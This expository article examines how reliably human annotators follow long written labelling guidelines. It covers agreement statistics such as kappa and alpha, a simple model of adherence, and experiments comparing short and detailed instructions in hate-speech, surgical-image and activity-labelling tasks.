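# How faithfully people apply long written guidelines

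## Written guidelines and how adherence to them is measured

Annotation guidelines are written instructions for labelling cases, and anyone who labels cases by them is an annotator. Clinical coders use them to turn patient records into standard codes, content moderators use them to decide which posts stay up, and AI developers give them to the people who label training data. In a typical case, an annotator has to mark every piece of clothing in a photograph of a woman taking a selfie in front of a full-length mirror. Her blouse and shorts obviously count, but the annotator has to decide whether their reflection does too.

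Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, describes taking a qualifying test for Remotasks, a website that pays people for small labelling jobs. One question was whether to label a shirt's reflection in a photograph. The correct answer was yes, although most people would leave the reflection out because it can't be worn. A machine-learning system gets only pixels, and in pixels a shirt and its mirror image look the same. If annotators label one and skip the other, the system gets inconsistent examples to learn from, so somebody adds a rule that reflections must be labelled.

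### How a guideline grows

A guideline usually contains a definition of each category, some criteria, examples, and rulings on awkward cases. *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023) presents one for classifying sentences as subjective or objective. It lists five conditions, any one of which makes a sentence subjective, such as sarcasm or an explicit opinion of the author's. Under its rulings, a verbatim quotation is objective because the writer of the article didn't create its content. A sentence in which authors merely state their own feelings is also objective, because nobody is a better source on those feelings. Antici and colleagues concede that this may seem counter-intuitive.

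The rulings came out of disagreements. In a first pilot, seven annotators labelled 270 sentences, discussed the ambiguous ones and refined the guidelines to deal with them. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the same cycle as standard practice: several annotators label the same documents, and project staff measure how often they agree and revise the guideline wherever ambiguity caused trouble. If a new annotator does badly in training, the paper favours revising the guideline again over retraining the person. The cycle has no step for removing rules, so the guideline tends to get longer.

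The clothing guideline also grew, reaching 43 printed pages by the time Dzieza passed the test and started paid work. Under its rules, leggings and costumes count as clothing, but tights and armor don't, and neither does a towel, even when someone is wearing it. A former employee of Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks, told Dzieza that the rules start out relatively simple, but the engineers start arguing with each other once the first thousand images come back. In an interview for Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023), Dzieza recalled similar questions, such as whether chain mail is a shirt.

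### Length and complexity

Guideline length is the amount of text, in words or pages. Guideline complexity is the number of categories, rules and exceptions, plus the dependencies between them. Longer guidelines are often more complex, so the two are easy to confuse. Dzieza's introductory course was long for what it contained, because it repeated one direction (label real items that real people can wear) over picture after picture, in coloured capitals. The 43 pages for the paid work were both long and complex, since knowing the ruling on leggings didn't help with labelling flippers.

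Short guidelines can also be hard to apply. The summary by Antici and colleagues is well under a page long. Six of their seven annotators had a doctorate or were working towards one, yet the group's agreement was only 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Some of the disagreement surely comes from the subject, since people differ about what counts as an opinion, so the figure doesn't measure only how hard the rules are.

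Dependencies are easier to see in a decision table. A guideline with six yes-or-no questions is short, but if the label depends on the combination of answers, there are 64 combinations to get right. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), physicians traced patients' notes through the decision tree of a lung cancer treatment guideline, where each answer determines the next question. They took 46.5 minutes per case on average, though they presumably spent much of that time reading the notes.

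### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that two people can match by luck, and they match by luck very often when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

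P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts as hateful or not hateful, and agree on 92. If each annotator calls 10 posts hateful, they would both choose "hateful" by chance for 1% of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and both choose "not hateful" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Expected agreement is then 0.82, and kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. If each calls half the posts hateful, expected agreement is 0.50, and the same 92 matches give a kappa of 0.84.

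| Each annotator calls hateful | Both "hateful" | Only one "hateful" | Both "not hateful" | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 posts | 6 | 8 | 86 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 50 posts | 46 | 8 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The lower score is fair because nearly all of the 92% agreement comes from posts that neither annotator flagged. When each annotator calls 10 posts hateful, they agree on only 6 of the 14 that at least one of them flags.

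Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to any number of annotators. It uses the share of annotator pairs that agree on each case and estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with missing labels and can count small disagreements on a rating scale less than large ones. James warns that the terms commonly used to grade these scores, such as "moderate" or "substantial", have no universally accepted thresholds.

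Raw agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one group of annotators had an average agreement of 73.9% but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.20, which implies that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, doubt that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, suits data like theirs at all. Their overall kappa for labels on tweets was 0.66, with lower values in samples where almost all or almost none of the tweets were antisemitic. Their doubt seems too strong, because a low kappa on a lopsided sample usually means that the annotators disagreed about a large share of the rare cases, which are often the ones a project wants to find. The figure does become unstable, though, when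 there are very few rare cases. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, got a negative alpha for one very rare category and attributed it to sparse data rather than real disagreement.

Jikeli and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that kappa requires people to label independently. Many projects let annotators talk to each other. Antici and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.51, which rose to 0.83 after pairs of annotators discussed the ambiguous sentences. The second number is high mostly because the annotators had set out to agree.

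Annotators also disagree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while different workers matched each other 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both rates would probably be higher on ordinary data. Still, the small gap between them suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individuals labeling inconsistently.

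### Agreement without adherence

Adherence is a separate matter: it is whether the annotator reached the label by applying the guideline. Whether a project should even want it depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation. Descriptive annotation collects people's own views, much as a survey does, with a prompt like "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Disagreement is then useful information about what people believe. Prescriptive annotation asks people to put their own views aside and apply the one in the guideline. A social media company needs this if it wants to train a model to enforce a single policy. (Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.)

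Under the prescriptive approach, Röttger and colleagues call disagreement between annotators "a call to action", because either someone misapplied the guideline or the guideline needs work. They also accept that no guideline has complete coverage, where coverage is the share of cases in which the text determines the label. In the remaining cases, annotators have only their own judgement.

A high kappa in prescriptive work is therefore weaker evidence of adherence than it seems. Two annotators who have never opened the clothing guideline might both leave the mirror reflection unmarked, because that is their default judgement, the label they would give with no guideline. They would agree perfectly and both be wrong. James notes that agreement shows consistency but doesn't establish validity, and that tight deadlines can increase agreement because hurried people fall back on superficial judgements.

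Measuring accuracy, the share of labels that match a reference label from an expert or auditor, would reveal the mistake about the mirror but not that neither annotator had read anything. If default judgement gives the same label as the guideline on nine images out of ten, a person who skips the guideline scores 90%. Content moderators' audit scores have the same limitation.

In *Play Favorites* (2025), trained annotators rated the output of language models, with three annotators per item. On a random subset of 210 items, their labels matched those of a more expert team 91% of the time on average, and over the whole dataset all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. The paper presents the 91% as an indication that the annotators understood the guidelines as well as the more experienced team did. That may well be true, but finding out how much of the 91% is due to the guidelines would require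 either testing people without the guidelines on the same 210 items or looking only at items where the guidelines and common sense give different answers.

### Recording the rule

A more direct approach is to have annotators record which rule they used. Jikeli and colleagues divided the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism into 12 paragraphs, and annotators who labelled a tweet antisemitic had to select the paragraph that applied. If they personally found a tweet antisemitic but no paragraph covered it, they had to label it "not antisemitic" and tick a box to register disagreement with the definition. They could also tick the box when the definition covered a tweet they did not personally find antisemitic. The box is useful because it lets annotators record their own judgement separately from the label.

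In that design, an annotator can choose the label first and then look for a paragraph to justify it. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Let Guidelines Guide You* and address it by hiding the labels. Their annotators see only the rules and record which of them fit the case, and a mapping that the annotators never see converts each rule into a label.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried this on 200 sentences from the subjectivity task, with 12 rules, five of which led to "subjective" and seven to "objective". Two annotators recorded rules and two others gave labels in the ordinary way. The two pairs had fairly similar levels of agreement on labels. In the two batches of 100 sentences, alpha was 0.46 and 0.58 for the pair recording rules, and 0.54 and 0.62 for the ordinary pair. The pair recording rules agreed less on the rules themselves, with an alpha of only 0.29 and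 0.39.

The two annotators who recorded rules chose different ones for 115 sentences, but their labels still matched on 66 of these. Their labels also matched on the 85 sentences for which they chose the same rules. An ordinary project would have counted all 151 matches as successes, although the annotators had used different rules in 44% of them.

Not all 66 were mistakes. A sentence can be sarcastic and also state an opinion, and when the two annotators discussed their disagreements over rules, they kept both choices in 15 cases. But in 72 cases they chose one annotator's answer over the other's, and in 25 they agreed on an answer that neither had originally given.

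The pair who worked in the ordinary way told the researchers that they relied on their own criteria and consulted the guideline mainly for difficult sentences. This isn't necessarily rule-skipping (failing to apply a rule that covers the case), because someone who has learned the rules doesn't need to look them up each time. But labels based on remembered rules look the same in the data as labels based on default judgement.

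Recording rules takes about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. The study had only two people per method, so any difference between the methods could be a difference between the people. Ruggeri and colleagues describe adherence under their method as guaranteed by definition, which overstates it. An annotator can still pick the wrong rule, and can easily guess which label a rule about sarcasm leads to, so could choose the rule to fit the label. The method's main benefit is a record that someone else can check. The physicians in *CancerGUIDE* left a fuller record by writing down every node they passed through in the decision tree as well as the endpoint, so a reader can find the exact question at which two of them diverged.

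Outsiders can rarely make such checks on published data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported training annotators for 18.7% of the tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Where the guidelines were not released, a reader may find an agreement score such as kappa but cannot check the labels against the rules.

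## Why more rules can raise or lower agreement

A new rule usually helps with the kind of case that prompted it. Annotators who know the rule on mirrors, for example, no longer have to decide for themselves whether a reflected shirt counts. Each such rule covers more cases, but it also gives every annotator more to read, remember or look up, and reconcile with the rest of the guideline, even though most photographs have no mirror in them. Agreement can therefore rise or fall as a guideline grows.

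### A simple model

Suppose an annotator applies the guideline in a share *a* of cases (adherence) and falls back on default judgement in the rest. Let *c* be the accuracy of the labels when the annotator applies the text, and *d* the accuracy of default judgement. Then:

accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × d

The table uses made-up figures to compare a short guideline with a long one that is more accurate but that people apply less often.

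| Guideline | Adherence (a) | Accuracy when applied (c) | Overall accuracy if d = 0.70 | Overall accuracy if d = 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| Long | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.845 | 0.945 |

People who apply the long text make a fifth as many mistakes as people who apply the short one. But they apply the long text only half the time, so with default judgement at 0.70, it still scores eight points lower. Adherence can fall from 0.90 to about 0.78 before the extra rules do net harm.

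If default judgement is right 90% of the time, the two guidelines tie, since skipping the rules then costs much less.

In real projects, though, *d* varies from case to case. People write rules for the cases that intuition gets wrong, so *d* may be close to zero for mirror reflections even if it is 0.90 for photographs in general. Annotators probably skip the guideline most when they feel sure of the answer. That is harmless when they are right, but many would be wrongly sure that a shirt's reflection doesn't count as a shirt.

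Adding a rule can raise accuracy while lowering agreement. Suppose everyone's default judgement on the mirror photographs is to leave the reflection out. Without a rule, annotators agree perfectly and are all wrong. If the rule is added and a share *a* of annotators apply it, two annotators picked at random agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.82 when *a* is 0.90. When *a* is 0.50, agreement falls from 100% to 50%, even though accuracy on these photographs rises from 0 to 50%.

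The same rule raises agreement if people's default judgements were evenly split, from 0.50 to about 0.63 when half the annotators apply it. A fall in agreement after a revision therefore doesn't prove that the revision was a mistake.

### Rules per case

The total number of rules matters less than the number that a single case triggers. If an annotator misses each applicable rule 3% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance of applying all *n* of them is 0.97 to the power *n*:

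| Rules the case triggers | Cases in which the annotator applies all of them |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 20 | 54% |

A guideline with 500 rules can thus be easier to apply than one with 20, if each case triggers only one of the 500 and the annotator can find it. (Missing a rule doesn't always change the label, so the share of correct labels would be higher than the table's figures.)

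The total number of rules still matters because rules can conflict. Ten rules form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each pair is a possible contradiction. Most pairs never apply to the same case, since a ruling on leggings has nothing to do with one on chain mail. But in the subjectivity task, sarcasm makes a sentence subjective and verbatim quotation makes it objective, so annotators need to know which rule to follow when a journalist quotes somebody being sarcastic. The guideline's author has to notice the conflict and add another rule to resolve it.

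Treating missed rules as independent is a strong assumption. At the opposite extreme, if 3% of annotators never opened the guideline and everyone else applied it perfectly, each rule would still go unapplied 3% of the time. But annotators would apply all twenty rules in 97% of cases, compared with 54% if misses were independent.

Something between the two is more likely. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) observed nursing-home inspectors at work in the United States. The inspectors started resident interviews at the top of a set list of questions, but they often ran out of time or the resident got tired, so they asked the early questions properly and fudged or ignored the later ones. When misses cluster like this, more cases are fully correct than a calculation that treats misses as independent implies, but the same rules are missed repeatedly.

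The 3% miss rate may also rise as the guideline gets longer. If it reaches 10%, an annotator facing twenty applicable rules will apply all of them only 12% of the time.

### Memory and search

People can miss a rule even when they remember it, a failure psychologists call goal neglect. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes how a participant can state a rule yet make no attempt to follow it. To test for goal neglect in patients with frontal lobe damage, the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues devised a task in which pairs of characters appear in quick succession. They then found the same failure in a normal sample.

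*Inattention and task switching performance* summarises an explanation in which people build a working model of a task from its instructions. More complex instructions add more components to the model. These components compete for limited capacity, and the person fails to act on some of them.

*Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* offers weak support. Its researchers expected harder instructions to cause errors by degrading the brain's record of the rules, but they found no such degradation in patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex. They suggested that participants might be retrieving the right rule and then failing to carry it out. The support is weak because they proposed this explanation only after getting a null result.

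If goal neglect does affect annotators, passing a quiz on the guideline is poor evidence that someone will apply it an hour later. The effect is probably smaller in annotation than in the laboratory, since annotators can usually look back at the text and don't have to follow a rapid sequence of characters.

Looking back through the guidelines takes effort, however, and people tend to stop searching once they have an answer that seems good enough, which is called satisficing. An annotator who is paid per task and feels 95% sure of a label has little reason to spend two minutes looking for a ruling that probably confirms it.

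The nursing-home inspectors searched in much this way. They had to check more than 500 federal rules and, in most states, many state rules too. According to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, they relied on a general sense of what the rules were for, such as good infection control, which probably came more from their professional training than from the law. They decided whether a home had violated that general sense, and only then looked for a numbered rule to cite. The team leader marked all the remaining rules "met" without reading them. One inspector estimated that they used a tenth of their state's rules repeatedly and said that most of the rest "are never used."

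Inspectors who do this judge as they would without the rules, then choose a rule to fit the judgement. A long list of rules can therefore widen their discretion, even though lawmakers add rules to narrow it. An inspector who wanted to go easy on a home could cite a problem under a minor rule, while one who wanted to be tough could cite the same problem under several.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about whether detailed rules are worth having. A rule, in the usual legal sense, specifies what to do in a given circumstance, while a standard sets a goal and leaves the means open, as in "the dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff".

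In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, while a standard gets its content only when somebody judges a particular case. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation will come up often.

The argument carries over to annotation fairly directly. Suppose a ruling takes each of 1,000 annotators a minute to read, and saves half a minute of pondering whenever it applies. It needs 2,000 applicable cases before it saves any time at all, on top of what it cost to write. A ruling on mirror selfies might manage that, and one on flippers might not. (The ruling may be worth having anyway if consistency on flippers matters a lot.)

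Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) analyses both in terms of the cost of information. A rule can be as simple as a speed limit, while a standard can come with a long list of factors to weigh. Shortening a guideline is therefore a different change from replacing its rules with general principles, although projects may well do both at once.

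The nursing-home study most directly challenges the idea that more precise standards produce more consistent ratings. Australia introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including one on a "homelike environment", and the Braithwaites were at first sure that nobody could rate them reliably. They placed an independent rater in a sample of about 50 homes at the same time as the government's team. The rater's and the team's total scores before they conferred had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, and they gave the same rating on "homelike environment" in 88% of homes.

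Agreement looked much lower in the United States. In Tennessee, a second team cited 25% of the rules that the first team had cited. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams agreed on 8% of the 437 deficiencies that either found in 20 homes.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Australian coefficient compares total scores, while the American percentages count only the rules that at least one team flagged. If both Wisconsin teams checked about 500 rules in each home, they made 10,000 pairs of ratings and differed on about 400, which is 96% raw agreement. Kappa would still be only around 0.1, so the inspections do look unreliable, but the contrast with 0.93 exaggerates the gap. Timing also explains some of the gap. The federal team in Wisconsin arrived an average of one month after the state team, and in a study in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams visited together,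 the overlap was 58%.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite raise further doubts themselves, including that the samples were small. With 500 rules, two teams can see the same problem and cite different ones. Improper use of restraints, for example, could count against a home under the rules on restraint, physicians' orders, resident choice or freedom of movement. The Australian visits may also have been consistent partly because they were shallow. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, while the Australian visits consistently missed such problems.

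The two countries differed in more than the number of rules. Australian teams discussed the evidence on every standard and had to give the home's management reasons for each rating. The Braithwaites argue that a short list makes this possible. That is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of the short list from the effect of the discussion. Their account of how inspectors coped with 500 rules, based on watching 44 American inspections, is better evidence than the reliability figures.

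### Error or competence

Research on workplace procedures is split on whether a missed rule is simply a mistake, as it seems to be if the only aim is to apply the text. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed the literature since 1986 and found two opposed views. In the top-down view, rules are fixed limits that management imposes on workers, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up view, the workers are the experts, and much of their skill is in adapting rules to situations that vary more than any rulebook allows for.

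Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, makes the case for the bottom-up view. Investigators often find that somebody broke a procedure before an accident, but people also break procedures on days when nothing goes wrong, so studying accidents alone proves little about whether the violations caused them. Aircraft mechanics regularly improvise because the right part is missing or the plane has to leave in half an hour. Their supervisors read a signature on the job sheet as proof that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics mean only that they got the job done. Similarly, a correct label doesn't show whether the person who chose it followed the guidelines.

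Workers can stick to a procedure that no longer fits, or depart from it and make things worse, and managers may blame them either way. Dekker therefore doesn't conclude that people should simply use their judgement. More pressure to comply reduces bad improvisation but leads to more mistakes from following procedures too rigidly. Adding procedures may not prevent the next accident, and telling people to follow the rules more carefully may not raise compliance.

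Adapting rules to the situation creates a problem for annotators that Dekker's mechanics mostly don't face, because the people who use the labels need them to be consistent. An inspector in Chicago found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet, which was against the regulations. Neither resident was able to use the toilet, and moving either of them would have been upsetting, so the inspector let it go but warned the home that a colleague might cite it. The decision was sensible, but it made the inspections less reliable, and an auditor working from the text would have scored it as an error.

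The bottom-up view is more useful for cases that a guideline doesn't cover, where annotators have to work out what its author would have wanted. Under the top-down view, the only answer to such cases is to add more rules. Following Hale and Borys, *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* lists this "rule book growth" as a weakness of top-down rules, and lists being easy for novices to follow as a strength. The study also describes military staff who had trouble finding the right procedure on their iPads during training. Someone then built a single file with shortcuts to every procedure, which made them easier to find without removing any rules.

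In practice people mix the two approaches. In *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues found this among workers in healthcare, construction and logistics, with top-down rules more common where conditions were controlled. Most of this research is based on observation and interviews. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that researchers who had studied both approaches still wanted experiments comparing workers' performance under different conditions.

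### What the theories predict

Together these ideas make several predictions that data on annotators can test:

- The first few rules should help most, because they deal with the commonest disagreements. Later rules cover rarer cases and cost about as much to read. Accuracy should eventually fall if adherence drops fast enough, and if adherence holds steady it shouldn't fall at all.
- Between guidelines of the same length, the one that applies more rules to each case should produce more errors. Extra examples of a familiar rule should do less damage than extra exceptions.
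- Annotators should skip rules mostly when the rules are rare, come late in the text or go against intuition. Accuracy on ordinary cases would barely register this.
- Detailed rules should help novices more than experienced annotators, who already have workable habits and may resist changing them.
- Better search, or a display of only the relevant rules, should help more with long guidelines than with short ones. If people still make the error with the right rule in front of them, the cost of finding it can't be the reason, and goal neglect, an unclear rule or plain disagreement with it becomes more likely.

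## Experiments that vary the instructions annotators receive

Several research teams have had people label the same cases under different instructions. Keeping the cases the same makes this a better test of the predictions above than comparing finished projects. But most of these experiments changed several things about the instructions at once, so it is harder to tell whether length, complexity or coverage caused the difference in results.

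### A short definition and a detailed guideline

Röttger and colleagues found the largest effect. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group gave personal opinions, with the low agreement described earlier. The second had a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. The third had a detailed guideline, which they could open through a link in the prompt.

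| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. Annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving personal opinions, which suggests that they were mostly giving personal opinions too. With the detailed guideline, the share of pairs that disagreed fell from 27.5% to 6.3%.

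The agreement and kappa figures imply that chance agreement was similar in all three groups, at 67% to 71%, so the detailed group didn't reach 94% agreement by giving almost every post the same label.

The design favoured a large effect. Röttger and colleagues drew all 200 posts from an older dataset in which three annotators had labelled each post, choosing only posts that had split the annotators two to one. They also recruited equal numbers of men and women for each group, expecting this to increase disagreement. They note that annotators can agree very well on clear-cut posts even with minimal guidelines, so detailed guidelines would increase agreement less on such posts.

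The experiment didn't measure adherence, and Röttger and colleagues don't report checking whether anyone opened the link. Most people probably did, since the rise in agreement is hard to explain otherwise. Suppose two annotators who both applied the guideline always agreed, and all other pairs agreed only as often as the short-definition group. For overall agreement to reach 93.7%, both annotators must have applied the guideline in about 77% of pairs, which means that about 88% of annotators applied it. This estimate is rough, and it counts people who worked through the whole text the same as people who picked up one memorable rule and used it for everything.

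The comparison also has a small flaw. The detailed group's prompt included a request to judge objectively and disregard personal feelings about the post, but the prompt printed for the short-definition group has no such request. It seems unlikely that one sentence could raise kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but it may account for some of the gain.

So a detailed text can get people to agree on cases they would otherwise disagree about. The experiment tested only one text, so it can't show whether a guideline half as long would have worked as well, or one ten times as long less well. The annotators labelled 200 posts each and earned at least £16 an hour, so they had more reason to learn the rules than somebody paid a few cents to label a single post.

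Short definitions have failed in more than one experiment. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 56 people to two versions of a survey about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. One version showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, so nobody had to look it up or remember it. The other had no definition.

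Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Agreement was very low on every question in both groups, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. With 25 people in one group and 31 in the other, the survey could easily have missed a small improvement, but not one as large as Röttger and colleagues found.

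Participants who were shown the definition noticed it. They wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets on average, compared with 17.6% for those who weren't shown it. Their answers about whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants partly adopted the definition as their own opinion. But the participants still disagreed about which tweets met it.

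The trouble is presumably that the definition prohibits attacks on people because of their ethnicity or religion, among other things, without specifying what an attack is. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which generalises and may be unfair, but isn't clearly hate speech. Even the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled tweets themselves. They concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions, and the result from Röttger and colleagues supports this.

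### Shortening a long text

In the first of two studies in *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?* (Quint, Theocharis and colleagues, 2026), lab participants judged whether posts violated the published rules of ten social media platforms. Their judgements were inconsistent with each other, especially for platforms with longer rules, even though more detail might be expected to increase agreement.

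Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2024) had presented preliminary results from this work in a talk with the same title. They tracked how 337 participants browsed the guidelines. Longer guidelines that required more clicks tended to take people more time and to produce less consistent answers. The researchers suggested that shorter, more user-friendly guidelines might help people understand the rules.

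Their second study tested part of this idea in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. They shortened Meta's guidelines without simplifying the rules, and people disagreed just as much about what the platform moderates.

The second study provides better evidence on length. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned participants, but they couldn't randomly assign guideline lengths to platforms. Platforms with long guidelines differ from the others in many ways, and with only ten platforms it's hard to isolate the effect of length.

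Complexity is the most obvious problem. In *Written for Lawyers or Users?*, Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues (2025) measured the length, readability and semantic complexity of 89 platforms' guidelines. The largest platforms tended to have the longest and most semantically complex guidelines. People may also have ideas about what a large platform allows, from years of using it or reading about it, and apply those instead of the text. The number of clicks may also matter, since a long document is easier to search on one page than spread over thirty.

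The posts can matter as well. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) has figures for four annotation tasks, which aren't an experiment but show how misleading such comparisons can be:

| Task | Guideline length (characters) | Length of each item (characters) | Items on which at least four annotators agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DisPA | 4,499 | 22 | 80.1% |
| MedEE | 4,624 | 261 | 61.1% |
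| BillSC | 9,236 | 160 | 86.1% |
| SocialTC | 27,529 | 2,700 | 44.8% |

The task with the longest guideline had the lowest agreement, but its annotators also had to read items at least ten times as long as anyone else's. Among the other three tasks, the one with the longest guideline had the highest agreement. Agreement differed by 19 points between two tasks whose guidelines were almost the same length.

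The null result in the second study by Quint and colleagues needs some care too. They interpret it as a sign that platforms should write clearer guidance with more examples, which may be right. But there are at least three reasons why shortening might not help:

- The rules themselves are hard to apply, and the shorter text contains the same rules.
- The posts are ambiguous enough that people would disagree under any reasonable rules.
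- People judge mostly by their own opinions whichever version they get.

The last of these would make any edit to the text useless. Telling them apart would require a group of annotators who received no guideline. If that group disagreed as much as the others and about the same posts, the text probably had little effect.

A shorter text that produces the same amount of disagreement still takes people less time to read. For a platform with many users, or a project with hundreds of annotators, the time saved could be worth the effort of editing.

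### Adding words and pictures

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, come closest to testing a series of growing lengths. Their annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The researchers wrote three sets of instructions as slides:

- 168 words on seven slides, covering the commonest situations.
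- 446 words on ten slides, adding counterexamples and uncommon situations, such as text that appears over the image.
- 961 words on 16 slides, adding annotated pictures and some rare cases.

Each of the 864 annotators saw only one set of instructions. Of the annotators, 156 worked for four professional annotation companies, and the other 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The four companies and Mechanical Turk each supplied four annotations for each of the same 234 frames under each set of instructions, or 14,040 annotations in all.

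Rädsch and colleagues counted a severe error when an annotation had no overlap with the reference, for example because the annotator missed an instrument completely. Lengthening the instructions from 168 to 446 words raised the number of severe errors by a median of 0.4% across the five providers, with individual results ranging from a 32% fall to a 15% rise. Adding the pictures reduced severe errors for every provider, by a median of 34%. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the shortest instructions.

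The benefit came mostly from difficult images. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures didn't significantly improve how accurately they outlined it.

The extra text seems to have failed even though it covered more cases. Those cases were common enough to affect the results, since the researchers had hand-picked about 100 of the 234 frames for difficulties such as motion blur, poor lighting and overlaid text. Perhaps annotators read about text overlays and still didn't know what to do when they saw one, or perhaps they skimmed. Most of the 298 professionals surveyed, however, agreed that comprehensive text improves annotation quality.

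The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the version before it, including some new cases, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pictures alone. Rädsch and colleagues also gave each provider the three versions in order, shortest first and at least ten days apart, so that nobody would pass the detailed instructions to colleagues who were supposed to work without them. Later groups could therefore have benefited from what their company had already learned. If that had mattered much, though, the middle version should have shown some improvement too.

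Instructions also improved annotations more than review did. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) used the same three sets of instructions to study the experienced workers who review and correct annotations at the four companies. With the shortest instructions, review didn't substantially improve the annotations. With the longer ones, it left the median score for overlap with the reference unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Reviewers had the same slides as the annotators, so when the slides lacked a rule on text overlays, reviewers were in no better position to correct mistakes about them.

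Adding pictures to the instructions reduced crowdworkers' severe errors by 14%, compared with a median of 34% for professionals at annotation companies. About a fifth of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted to collect the payment, which better instructions are unlikely to prevent.

### More categories

Complexity can also rise while the text stays short, if the same task has more labels. At a 2017 workshop on annotating human activity, Yordanova, Paiement and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in Annotation of User Data for Ubiquitous Systems*, had participants label a video of somebody making brownies. The simple list had seven actions, such as "get ingredients", "clean" and "prepare". The complex list had 14, including "stir", "shake", "fill" and "turn on". Each participant used one of two pieces of software, and agreement was lower with the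 complex list in both:

| Software | Mean kappa, simple list | Mean kappa, complex list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMIS | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SPHERE | 0.34 | 0.17 |

These numbers are only an illustration, as Yordanova and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from untrained annotators, three using MMIS and five using SPHERE. Participants complained that the video was fast and shaky and that it was hard to remember all the labels. Those using SPHERE had to scroll to see the labels, which may be why agreement fell further there.

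Some of the fall in agreement is probably due to the finer labels themselves. When somebody beats the batter, two annotators using the simple list would both choose "prepare". With the complex list, one might choose "stir" and the other "shake", even though both understand the video as well as before. A project could check for this by merging the complex labels back into the simple ones and recalculating kappa. If agreement returned to the simple list's level, the longer list would have done no harm at that level of detail, and the finer labels would add some information, though it would be partly unreliable. If agreement stayed lower, the longer list would have made people worse at the easy distinctions too.

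Participants did find the complex list more complete. They said it covered most or all of the actions in the video, while the simple list covered some or most.
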